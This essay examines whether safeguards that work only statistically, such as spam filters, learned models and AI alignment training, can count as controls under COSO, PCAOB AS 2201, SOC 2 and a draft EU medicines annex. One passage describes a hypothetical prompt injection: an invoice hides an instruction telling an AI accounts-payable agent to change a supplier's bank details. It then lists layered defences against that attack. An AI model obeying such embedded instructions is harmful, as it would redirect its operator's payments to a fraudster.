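# Can a safeguard that works only statistically count as a control in compliance and audit?

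## What a control is, and what it means for one to work only statistically

In compliance and audit, a control is a measure that an organisation relies on to prevent, detect or correct a defined unwanted event, such as a payment to a fraudster or a leak of customer data. A locked storeroom is a control, and so is a rule that two people must sign large cheques. Laws and standards in many fields require organisations to have controls, and someone then checks that the controls exist and work. Some safeguards, such as spam filters and the training that makes an AI model inclined to refuse harmful requests, stop most of the events they target and predictably let the rest through. Whether such a safeguard can count as a control depends partly on how broadly one defines "control" and partly on what people mean by "probabilistic".

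Accountants mostly take their definition of a control from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body funded by five American accounting and finance associations. COSO (2013) defines control activities as actions, established through policies and procedures, that help ensure people carry out management's directives for reducing risk. Under its *Principle 10*, these activities should reduce risks "to acceptable levels". Neither "help ensure" nor "acceptable" means that the unwanted event will never happen, and COSO says the whole system of internal control can provide only reasonable, not absolute, assurance.

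COSO's examples of controls include approvals, reconciliations, locked storage and the splitting of duties between people. Preventive controls stop an error as it arises, and detective controls find it afterwards. Controls also differ in precision. A purchasing manager who reviews every purchase above $1 million limits the company's exposure to large errors but does nothing about small ones, while software that compares the price on every order with a master list covers orders of any size. So a control can work perfectly on the cases it covers and still leave many uncovered. According to COSO, how precise a control needs to be depends on the amount of risk that management will tolerate.

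*Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a control more broadly, as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". Any process, policy, device or practice with that effect qualifies, as do "other conditions". A note to the definition adds that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A third edition had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026, so the wording may change.

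ISO's definition of a control clearly includes a safeguard that works only some of the time, but it also includes measures that hardly work at all. When an auditor or regulator decides whether to rely on a measure, the tests therefore matter more than the definition.

### Who tests a control, and for what

In a US listed company, management assesses the company's financial controls every year, internal auditors test many of them, and an outside accounting firm gives an independent opinion. The outside firm follows the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates such auditors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the firm may use the internal auditors' work, but it needs to do more of the testing itself as the risk associated with a control rises. It should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. If a company outsources part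 of its accounting, a service auditor may test the supplier's controls and report on them. A report that describes those controls without testing them provides no evidence that they work.

In other fields, the tester may be a certifier or an inspector. A certifier is usually a private body that checks an organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate. An inspector works for a public authority and can often impose penalties. Broadly, all these testers check whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice, which auditors call design effectiveness and operating effectiveness.

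One of COSO's examples, the automatic approval of invoices, shows the difference. When a supplier's invoice arrives, software compares its unit price with the one on the purchase order. If the two agree within a tolerance the company has set, say 2 per cent, the software approves the invoice for payment. Otherwise, it flags the invoice for a person to investigate.

Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if it operated as described. This one would probably meet the objective of stopping suppliers from overcharging on price, but not that of avoiding payment for goods that never arrived, because a fake invoice with the right unit price would always pass. For that, the company would need a three-way match, which also checks the record of goods received. An auditor judges design by questioning staff, watching the process and reading the documents, often by following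 a single transaction from beginning to end.

Operating effectiveness is whether the control worked as designed over the period under examination. It may not have, for example because someone widened the tolerance to 20 per cent in August to clear a backlog, or because a clerk released the flagged invoices unread. The PCAOB ranks the auditor's methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, observation, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares results. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. A deviation is a tested instance in which the control did not operate as designed.

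With the invoice check, an auditor can usually attribute a wrong payment either to a gap in the rule or to somebody not following it. A miss is harder to classify when everyone expects the safeguard to miss one case in fifty. It is not obviously a deviation, since the safeguard did what its builders expected, nor obviously a design flaw, if the owner accepted that rate beforehand. One solution is to write the rate into the design. Design effectiveness then depends on whether missing one case in fifty is good enough for the objective, and operating effectiveness depends on whether the rate held in practice. Much of the disagreement about probabilistic controls is about whether an auditor or regulator may accept a miss rate as part of the design.

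### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People use "probabilistic" for at least three properties without distinguishing them. A system may give different outputs for the same input (variability). It may give the same output every time but be wrong on some share of inputs (error). Or it may have learned its behaviour from data, so that nobody can trace a decision to a written rule (opacity). For example, COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) conflates variability and error when it describes the technology's outputs as probabilistic and "confidently wrong".

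Error can occur without the other two. A spam filter might have one handwritten rule that blocks any message containing the word "lottery". It treats the same message the same way every time, and anyone can read the rule, but it misclassifies a lot of mail.

Real filters are better, and their makers publish how often they fail. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, runs a long list of tests on each message, adds up the scores of the tests that match, and treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. If the tests, the scores and the outside blocklists stay fixed, the same message gets the same total each time. The results file *stats-set1*, in the package for version 4.0.2, lists 58,060 misses among 417,689 spam messages (13.9 per cent) and 5,699 false alarms among 206,953 legitimate messages (2.8 per cent).

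The choice of denominator matters here. Those 58,060 misses are 13.9 per cent of the spam but only 9.3 per cent of all the mail in the test. SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages*, a page of the project's documentation, divides misses by spam and false alarms by legitimate mail:

FN% = (missed spam ÷ all spam) × 100

FP% = (legitimate mail flagged ÷ all legitimate mail) × 100

For a control, the first of these is the failure rate per demand, which is the proportion of times the safeguard fails when it is needed. The same page reproduces results from an older version at the same threshold, which missed 2.47 per cent of spam and flagged 0.03 per cent of legitimate mail. The software and the test mail both differ, so the gap does not show that the filter got worse. It does suggest that a failure rate depends on both the filter and the mail it receives, and that a rate measured on one stream of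 mail should not be applied to another without checking.

In an old version, 3.1, SpamAssassin's developers used a simple learning algorithm to fit the test scores to sample mail, aiming for about one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages. An administrator can still see which tests a message triggered and how much each one added to its total score.

Gmail's filters are more opaque. *Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019) describes learned filters that work alongside written rules and pick up patterns that human rule-writers might miss. Google says on its product page, *Gmail*, that it blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. This figure can't be compared directly with SpamAssassin's because the two cover different mail, but it gives no reason to think that a learned filter must be less reliable than a written one. Google blocks nearly 10 million spam messages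 a minute, and at that volume even a miss rate of one in a thousand would let through about 10,000 a minute.

A large language model, an AI system that generates text, usually has all three properties, though engineers can reduce the variability. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable but often doesn't. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns developers using Claude that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

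In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab explained why a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and occasionally a different word. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

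Making a model's output repeatable slows it down. In a timing test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's repeatable setup took 42 seconds to do work that ordinary software did in 26. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper on cultural values in language models, reports that throughput falls by roughly 33 per cent and notes that hosted services do not guarantee repeatable output. The variation can also affect whether answers are correct, unlike the harmless difference between "Queens" and "New York City". *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that, in tests of five hosted models under settings that should have made them deterministic, accuracy differed by up to 15 per cent between runs.

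None of this engineering makes a model's answers more accurate. A model that gives the same wrong answer 1,000 times out of 1,000 is fully deterministic, but its behaviour is no easier to trace to a written rule than before.

Each of the three properties also creates a different problem for an auditor. Variability weakens re-performance, since a second run may differ from the first even when nothing has broken. Error means that a few successful tests prove little, so the auditor has to estimate an error rate. Opacity makes the control's design hard to judge, because there is no rule to read. Requiring a control to be deterministic addresses only the first problem.

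### Alignment training and the safeguards around a model

Model-level alignment is training that makes an AI model itself inclined to act as intended and to refuse harmful requests. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Anthropic explains that the model is not much good at following instructions at this stage. The developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank two or more sample answers to the same request, and the training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they ranked higher. If the rankers consistently prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse such requests, including many that no ranker ever saw. This inclination is stored in the model's numerical settings, not written into its code as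 a rule.

An external safeguard is a filter, permission, limit or human check placed around a model. Suppose the company with the invoice check now hands its accounts payable to an AI agent built on a language model, and a fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. Alignment training may lead the model to ignore the instruction or report it. Outside the model, a filter may catch the hidden text before the model reads it. The agent may lack permission to edit bank details, and a manager may have to approve any payment to a new account.

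The permission is a deterministic control because, if the company has configured it properly, it holds whatever the model outputs. The filter and the manager are probabilistic. Many filters are themselves learned models that miss some attacks, and a busy manager will sometimes approve the wrong payment. Safeguards outside the model can therefore be either deterministic or probabilistic, and a company that relies only on external safeguards may still be relying on probabilistic ones.

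Alignment training differs from all of these in what it covers and in who can examine it. A permission covers only the actions someone thought to restrict. The bar on editing bank details does not stop the agent from emailing a confidential price list to a competitor, whereas a well-trained model might decline to do either. However, the company can read its own permissions and test them in an afternoon, while the developer did the training, which left no rule to inspect. The company has to run its own trials or rely on someone else's tests to get evidence about the training, much as it does with an outsourced accounting service.

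Standard-setters, regulators and practitioners hold three views on whether a safeguard that works only statistically counts as a control. The first is that every control is statistical, because people and machines all fail sometimes, so a probabilistic safeguard differs from other controls only in degree. The second is that a control must give the same answer every time, as a draft EU rule on medicine manufacturing would require of AI models in critical uses. The third is that a probabilistic safeguard counts if someone sets an acceptable failure rate in advance and then measures whether the safeguard stays within it.

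## The view that every control is statistical: internal-control and auditing standards

Auditors have worked for decades with controls that sometimes fail, such as when a clerk skips a check or a manager approves a payment without reading it. Their standards include rules for deciding when such a control is still good enough. Proponents of the first view argue that if those rules can accommodate human error, they can also accommodate a filter that misses one case in fifty.

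The argument draws most of its support from AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for auditing the financial controls of US listed companies.

### What AS 2201 tolerates

Under AS 2201, a company's financial controls are effective if they provide reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. The auditor in turn needs reasonable assurance about whether the company has a material weakness, which is a control deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going unprevented or undetected. (A misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to investors.)

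Neither kind of assurance is a guarantee. The PCAOB requires auditors to warn investors in every report on internal control that, because of its inherent limitations, internal control "may not prevent or detect misstatements". The board attributes these limitations to lapses in judgement, breakdowns caused by human failures, collusion, and managers who override controls. It calls them "known features" of financial reporting, and says that companies can design safeguards to reduce the resulting risk but cannot eliminate it.

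A note in the standard applies the same reasoning to single controls. Because internal control cannot give absolute assurance, an individual control "does not necessarily have to operate without any deviation" to count as effective. Suppose an auditor samples the invoices that the matching software flagged and finds that a clerk released one of them unread. The auditor does not have to fail the control, but does have to consider how the deviation affects the risk attached to the control, how much more evidence is needed, and whether the control works. One unread invoice, released while a temp was covering the desk, might change little. If several had gone unread and all came from the same supplier, the auditor would probably start to consider fraud.

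Under PCAOB standards, the amount of evidence an auditor needs also depends on the risk associated with the control, which combines the risk that the control does not work with the risk that its failure would result in a material weakness. Factors that affect this risk include the size of the errors the control is meant to catch, the account's history of errors, the competence of the people involved, and the complexity of the control and the judgement it requires. An automated control generally carries less risk than one that relies on a person, provided the company controls who can change the software.

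A learned filter is hard to place on this scale. It is automated, which lowers the risk, but it is also complex and does work that would otherwise call for judgement, which both raise the risk. An auditor could reasonably put it near the top and ask for a lot of evidence before relying on it, but nothing in these provisions would exclude it.

In one respect, a filter is easier to test than a person. Re-performance ordinarily gives the auditor more evidence than the other methods, and an auditor can run thousands of cases with known answers through a filter overnight, which would be impossible with a manager. The auditor still has to test the control directly. Under AS 2201, a year without detected misstatements does not show that a control worked, since there may have been none for it to catch. An AI agent that has never paid a fraudster may likewise never have received a fraudulent request.

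### How auditors judge the severity of a failure

The severity of a control deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a misstatement, and on how large the misstatement could be. It does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred. The PCAOB takes the meaning of "reasonable possibility" from an older accounting standard, FAS 5, under which an event is reasonably possible if its chance is more than remote but less than likely. The board gives no number, and says that auditors can evaluate the possibility without quantifying the probability "as a specific percentage or range".

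No rule in AS 2201 disqualifies a control for missing 2 per cent of cases, which supports the first view, but no rule makes 2 per cent acceptable either. A percentage alone would be a poor test because the loss also depends on the amounts involved. Suppose a company receives 500 invoices a year that overcharge it, and a filter misses one in fifty of them, or about ten. If the average overcharge is $400, the company loses about $4,000, which would not be material for a listed company. If the average is $2 million, it loses about $20 million with the same filter. Under the second part of the severity test in AS 2201, the auditor therefore considers the amounts and the volume of transactions exposed to the deficiency. Several small deficiencies that affect the same account can also add up to a material weakness.

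The auditor must then consider compensating controls, meaning other controls that would catch what the deficient one lets through. A compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. In a case example from COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly expense. The team found the gap in its month-end variance analysis, which compares actual figures with expected ones, but the books closed late and the error contributed to an adjustment the following month. If the team had looked only at very large variances, it might have missed the gap.

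Under AS 2201, the auditor gives an opinion on a company's internal control as a whole and does not need enough evidence for a separate opinion on each control. This is probably the standard's most helpful feature for a company that wants to use a probabilistic safeguard, because a safeguard that would be inadequate alone may be adequate when combined with a good reconciliation.

### How SOC 2 reports record deviations

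Outside financial reporting, many companies get assurance about a technology supplier from a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, created these reports for suppliers whose systems hold or process other companies' data. An independent accountant examines the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often three to twelve months.

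A type 2 report lists the controls, the test the accountant applied to each and the result. It describes any deviations, typically with the number of items tested and the number that failed. For example, the supplier might have been late in cancelling system access for two out of 40 departing employees. The supplier's management can add an explanation. The accountant also gives an overall opinion, which can be favourable despite the deviations if the evidence as a whole shows that the supplier met the criteria.

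Reporting two failures in 40 tests comes close to publishing a failure rate, but it describes past performance. The supplier's written control almost certainly requires it to cancel access promptly in every case, and the supplier did not promise in advance to be late no more than 5 per cent of the time. The reader has to decide whether the result is good enough.

The PCAOB makes that decision part of the audit when a listed company outsources work that affects its financial statements. The supplier usually provides a SOC 1 report, a related type that covers controls over financial reporting. The company's auditor has to look at the period the tests covered, how the tested controls relate to the company's own, and the results. If much time has passed since the tests, the auditor should also ask management whether the supplier's controls have changed. This last step could matter more for an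 AI supplier than for a payroll bureau, because an AI supplier may update its model several times a year.

### How often human reviewers fail

The first view relies heavily on a comparison with people, especially managers who review figures. In a typical management review control, a controller reads the month's results, compares them with the budget and asks about anything surprising. This control can fail even when the controller reads and signs the report, because a person can look at an error and not notice it.

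Auditors can check whether the review took place and whether the reviewer followed up on anomalies. It is harder to establish how many anomalies the reviewer missed, and AS 2201 does not require anyone to estimate that number. These controls appear to be a weak spot. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that the US Federal Housing Finance Agency told the PCAOB in 2026 that "management review of controls" was among the areas with persistent evidence of audit challenges. However, that comment is a criticism of audits and does not measure how often managers miss anomalies.

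Supporters of the first view treat the lack of a measured error rate for human reviewers as an argument in their favour. A company that replaces an unmeasured reviewer with a filter known to miss 2 per cent of cases has more evidence about its control than before, and the new control may also be better. But showing that the filter is at least as reliable as the reviewer requires an error rate for the reviewer too. Without one, the comparison shows only that both sometimes fail. A company could estimate that rate by planting known errors in the material its managers review and counting how many they find, which is roughly how it would test the filter.

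### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO's February 2026 guidance on generative AI has less authority than its 2013 framework. AS 2201 requires the auditor to use the same "suitable, recognized" control framework that management used for its annual evaluation, and Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes the 2013 framework as the most commonly used one for financial reporting. Although COSO is a private body, its framework is binding in practice on a company that has chosen it. The 2026 guidance is advice on applying that framework. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that the guidance did not go through COSO's formal process for issuing a framework, does not update the 2013 text, and does not set required controls.

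COSO advises companies to treat the outputs of generative AI as "claims requiring validation" and to have people check them in proportion to the risk. It also suggests that companies first ask whether they need generative AI at all, since rule-based automation is sometimes more reliable.

How much evidence a company needs depends on what COSO calls reliance, which occurs when management uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a financial control is well designed or works. In COSO's example, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. In its example of non-reliance, the AI suggests matches, but the person responsible for the control repeats the matching "on all or a sample of items" and documents the review.

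Where there is reliance, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other financial control. The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version. It should also be able to explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support both the design and the operation of the control. Without reliance, the expectations may be proportionately lower.

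The words "or a sample" blur this distinction. If a person repeats the matching for 50 entries out of 5,000, the company still depends on the AI alone for the other 4,950. The sample is useful evidence about the AI's error rate, but checking it does not correct errors in the other entries. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the accounting firm BDO, uses a different definition, under which reliance exists only where management has not "sufficiently" repeated or independently validated the work. The classification then depends on what counts as sufficient, which neither BDO nor COSO quantifies. A company could be tempted to check a few items and call the result non-reliance to avoid the stricter evidence requirements.

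COSO lists five approaches to testing, which companies can combine:

- In human-in-the-loop review, people check the AI's outputs. This ranges from redoing all of the work to sampling the exceptions.
- Performance testing means running the AI on a set of test cases to measure its accuracy and completeness, including on unusual cases.
- Multi-model validation compares the AI's output with that of another model or of a rule-based program.
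- Data analytics monitoring tracks outputs continuously for anomalies or drift, a gradual change in performance, with alert thresholds set according to risk.
- In third-party validation, an independent party reviews or certifies the model or its outputs, especially where the risk is high or the system comes from a vendor.

Performance testing is the most direct way to measure a failure rate, provided the test cases resemble the real ones. In another of COSO's case examples, a legal team's AI tool for finding termination clauses in contracts was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes, so an average over both would have been misleading for each. The team then had the system classify documents by type and send faxes to a person when its confidence was low.

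Multi-model validation measures how often the models disagree, which can differ from how often they are wrong because two models can agree on a wrong answer. The method therefore works only to the extent that the second model avoids the first one's mistakes.

### Automatic posting and the meaning of "control failure"

COSO's example of automatic posting comes closest to accepting a probabilistic control. An AI agent reconciles accounts by matching entries. It posts a match automatically only if the confidence score is above a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes into a queue, with enough context for a person to review it. Several people must approve any change to the threshold. The company also logs the evidence, samples the results afterwards to check their accuracy, and monitors the model for changes in behaviour.

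The threshold is a fixed rule, but it acts on a statistical score. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 matches a month, 8,500 of them score above the threshold, and 0.2 per cent of those are wrong. The agent then posts 17 wrong matches a month without anyone reviewing them first. Raising the threshold would probably reduce that number and lengthen the queue. COSO gives no acceptable figure, but it recommends tracking errors and reversals and periodically redoing reconciliations by hand, which only makes sense if some errors get through.

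In a second example, the control includes limits on failure rates. A company uses a model to monitor employees' expenses and sets minimum levels for the model's precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are problems, and recall is the share of problems that the model flags, so recall is one minus the failure rate per demand. If either figure falls below its minimum in any month, the company retrains the model. Before the new version goes live, people test it side by side with the old one, and both the control's owner and the reviewers sign off.

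COSO concludes, in a box headed "Looking ahead", that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change. It expects organisations to rely less on a single pass-or-fail measure and more on a set of tolerances, such as acceptable levels of error, data leakage and bias, and minimum levels of explainability. A lapse within those tolerances would then presumably not count as a control failure, although COSO does not say this.

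This is the closest a US standard-setter for internal control has come to endorsing a failure rate agreed in advance, and it is a forecast in non-binding guidance. If AS 2201 already settled the matter, COSO would have had little reason to suggest that the definition might change. KPMG's advice is also more cautious. It says that a company that changes an AI system, or the controls around it, because of problems with the system's output should consider whether those problems also indicate control deficiencies. KPMG also says that confidence scores and accuracy dashboards themselves need validation.

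### Companies, audit firms and regulators

The companies that have to operate these controls want to judge them by results. In 2026 Financial Executives International (FEI), one of COSO's five sponsors, published a framework on AI and internal control over financial reporting. Corporate controllers, chief accounting officers and other accounting leaders, mostly from very large public companies, wrote it with input from academics. FEI said in its announcement that the framework emphasises human oversight and the validation of outcomes, and does not attempt to audit the inner workings of "black box" systems. The framework includes four of COSO's five testing approaches and omits third-party validation.

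FEI argues in *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* that internal control has traditionally depended on a visible trail in which one person reviews, another approves, and the evidence remains. With AI, even the people responsible for a system may be unable to inspect the logic behind its output, so the company should test what it can observe. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company auditors, recommended the framework to audit committees in its *Audit Committee Insights* (2026).

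Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees both listed companies and the PCAOB, have asked for more than results. According to EY's *2025 AICPA & CIMA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025), Anita Doutt, a senior associate chief accountant, said that auditors should understand and document the design of a company's AI models, including the underlying data and assumptions. She also stressed human oversight of AI-driven controls, and said that they need more frequent monitoring than traditional systems because of model drift and vendors' changes.

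How far this conflicts with FEI's approach depends on what "design" covers. A company can document a model's task, inputs, instructions, version and thresholds without understanding its internal calculations, and an auditor might accept that as an account of the design. The training data is a bigger problem, because a company that buys access to a language model usually can't see it.

The SEC has not turned these remarks into detailed rules. According to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, said in June 2026 that the pace of change made prescriptive guidance hard to write. For now, COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance to management remain the main resources. Dusza's open questions included what assurance a company gets from its suppliers about the AI in their services.

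On 3 December 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on what the agency now calls "super intelligence" in financial reporting. Its subtitle is "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl said that management remains responsible for accurate financial statements and effective internal control, and cannot pass that responsibility to technology vendors. This supports the first view in that AI falls under the existing principles. It also means that a company can't rely on the vendor's assurances to settle whether a safeguard works.

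The PCAOB is still deciding how to update its standards for AI. In 2026 it asked for public comment, and its Office of the Chief Auditor is setting up a formal process for consultations on new AI questions, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society. The AICPA issued a practice aid on AI in October. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, and discusses how the difference between AI and standard automation may affect their risk assessment. Deloitte sees that difference as a "fundamental shift in mindset", from rule-based technology to models whose results inherently vary, and from checks at a single point in time to continuous monitoring. If Deloitte is right, auditors can keep their principles but will have to change much of their practice.

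The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has been more explicit about tolerating errors, though in auditors' tools rather than companies' controls. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) allows an audit firm to accept a higher risk of defective output from an AI tool if the expected audit risk (the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion) is still lower than with the alternatives. An AI tool that reads every contract and misses a few problems might be better than a person who reads 30 contracts carefully. The FRC leaves the tolerance for errors to professional judgement, and says it depends on how the firm will use the output and how much human review will follow.

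In one of the FRC's worked examples, a hypothetical firm uses an AI tool to summarise board minutes. The tool can be certified without "perfect accuracy" in testing, but the firm also requires its auditors to read the minutes themselves, because it doubts that current models are consistent enough to make this unnecessary. The example therefore shows a regulator accepting an imperfect tool alongside a full human check, which is much easier than accepting one in place of that check.

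### Whether an occasional lapse is the same as an expected miss

Someone could accept everything in AS 2201 about human fallibility and still reject a safeguard that misses one case in fifty. The standard distinguishes failures of operation from failures of design, and treats a design as deficient if the control would miss its objective even when it operated as designed. The note that tolerates deviations is about operation. A clerk who releases an invoice unread has departed from a sound procedure, and the company can find out why and act on it. A filter that misses its expected 2 per cent is working as designed, so on this reading its misses are a defect in its design and the note does not cover them.

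This reading of the note seems right, so the note alone gives the first view only weak support. The PCAOB's definition of a control objective supports that view better. Under the definition, an objective provides a criterion for judging whether the company's procedures give "reasonable assurance" of preventing or detecting a misstatement in time. A filter that stops 98 per cent of overcharges could, while working exactly as designed, meet an objective of reasonable assurance against material overcharging. It would fail if the objective were to stop every overcharge, but so would almost any other control.

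Companies also build known gaps into ordinary controls. Invoice software with a 2 per cent price tolerance passes every 1 per cent overcharge, and a purchasing manager may review only orders above $1 million. Auditors don't treat these gaps as design deficiencies if the amounts are small enough.

The gaps differ, though. The price tolerance lets through only overcharges of up to 2 per cent of the agreed price, so the company knows in advance which ones it will miss. With a learned filter, the company may know how many overcharges to expect to miss but not which ones, and a single miss could be for any amount. Auditors have to judge how large a misstatement could be, so a miss rate gives them only part of what they need. The company can supply the rest by capping the loss from any one miss, for example with a coded rule that stops the system from paying more than $50,000 without a manager's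 approval.

AS 2201 gives a company no way to agree on an acceptable miss rate with its auditor beforehand. Its nearest equivalent to a threshold is the level of assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". Two competent auditors could apply that test to the same filter, with the same measured miss rate, and reach different conclusions.

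## The view that a control must give the same answer every time

Two competent auditors are unlikely to disagree in this way about a coded payment limit. If a company's software stops every payment above $50,000 until a manager approves it, the auditors have no miss rate to argue about. Proponents of the second view want every important control to work like this, and would exclude safeguards from the most serious uses if they might give different results for the same case.

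They argue that an auditor can see from a fixed rule what it will miss, as with the price tolerance on invoices. A limit of $50,000, for example, won't stop a fraudster who splits $90,000 between two invoices, so the company knows to add another rule for that. If a bad payment gets through, an investigator can also run it through the rule again and find out why. The rule may not have covered the case, somebody may have changed the limit, or a manager may have approved the payment.

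An auditor also learns more from re-performance when the rule is fixed. If the auditor runs last March's payments through the software again and one gets a different answer, that single mismatch shows that something has changed. With a system that varies from run to run, the auditor would need many more runs to tell whether a mismatch came from a change or from normal variation.

### Testing an automated control once

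A fixed rule also saves the auditor work in later years. A clerk who checked invoices carefully last year may be overworked this year, or may have left, so the auditor has to test the clerk's work again. Good results last year may let the auditor test less, but not skip the test. Under AS 2201, the PCAOB allows a shortcut called benchmarking for entirely automated controls, because they are generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure.

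In the first year, the auditor tests the control to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor checks that the company still has effective controls over who can change its programs, who can access them and how it runs its computers. The auditor also verifies that the control itself has not changed since the baseline, for example by checking a report of when the company's programs were compiled. If both checks pass, the auditor may conclude, without repeating the tests, that the control still works.

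The PCAOB warns that a program that calculates interest may depend on a table of rates, and if someone corrupts the table, the unchanged program will produce wrong figures. A control can also stop being effective when an assumption behind it stops being true, as when a control is designed for a file containing only positive amounts and staff begin posting credits to the account. The auditor therefore has to set a new baseline from time to time.

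Benchmarking works because the output of an ordinary program depends only on its code, its settings and tables, and the input. If the code, settings and tables have not changed since last year, an invoice will get the same answer it would have got then. Thinking Machines Lab found that the output of a hosted language model can also depend on what else the server is doing. An auditor could therefore confirm that such a system had not changed and still not know how it would now answer a case from last year's test.

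The auditor may not be able to confirm that a hosted language model hasn't changed since it was tested. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers see or modify the source code, since the program is then unlikely to change. A hosted language model is just as closed to the customer, but Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the vendor may alter the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule. If the customer can't see these changes, it can't tell when its old test results stop applying.

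A weaker kind of benchmarking might still be possible. If a company runs a frozen model on its own servers and the mix of cases stays the same, a filter that missed 2 per cent of overcharges last year will probably miss about 2 per cent this year. But the company would be carrying forward an error rate rather than the answer to each case, and the PCAOB's provisions on benchmarking do not mention rates. The company would also have to show that the mix of cases had not changed, which is harder than showing that a program has not changed.

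### The draft EU rule on medicines

The clearest regulatory statement of this view comes from medicine manufacturing. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines consistently and to the right quality. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft GMP annex on AI for comment. The annex would also affect manufacturers outside Europe, because the EU expects those that export to it to follow its GMP rules.

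PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that learned from data and no longer change during use. Models that "might not provide identical outputs" for identical inputs should not be used in these applications, and neither should generative AI or large language models. For less critical work, manufacturers may use generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable.

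The drafters exclude models they call "probabilistic", by which they mean only that the output can vary for the same input. The draft accepts a model that gets some cases wrong if it gives the same wrong answer each time and meets the other requirements, which are demanding.

A manufacturer might use a camera system with a model that accepts or rejects vials of an injectable drug. The manufacturer first describes the task and the full range of images the model will receive, including rare ones. An expert in the process then chooses metrics, such as the share of cracked vials that the model rejects, and sets a minimum for each before testing begins. Each minimum should at least match the performance of the process the model replaces. If the existing inspection catches 90 per cent of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 90 per cent, so it may miss up to 10 per cent. The manufacturer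 therefore needs to know how well its existing process performs, but according to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human processes they are automating.

The test images must be independent of the training images. If the manufacturer sets them aside from a larger collection, the model's developers should never have had access to them, the system should log who opens or changes them, and nobody should keep copies elsewhere. A company too small to separate its staff completely may let someone who has seen the test data help with training, but only in a pair with a colleague who has not. The test set should include every relevant subgroup, such as each site or type of defect, with enough examples of each for adequate statistical confidence.

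During testing, the manufacturer should also record what led to each of the model's decisions. A heat map over the image could show whether a decision was based on the crack or on a reflection in the glass. Where the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided". Once the model is in use, the manufacturer monitors its performance and watches for drift in the images. After any change to the model, the system around it or the manufacturing process, the manufacturer has to decide whether to test again and justify not doing so.

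The draft's treatment of errors is much closer to the third view, which accepts a failure rate set in advance, than to the second. The draft also requires a safeguard to be repeatable to count as a control.

### What repeatability leaves out

That condition can rule out the more accurate of two models. Suppose the existing inspection misses 6 per cent of cracked vials. Model A misses 5 per cent and always gives the same answer for the same image. Model B misses 1 per cent on average, but sometimes gives different answers for the same borderline image. Under the draft, the manufacturer could use A but not B, although B would let through a fifth as many cracked vials.

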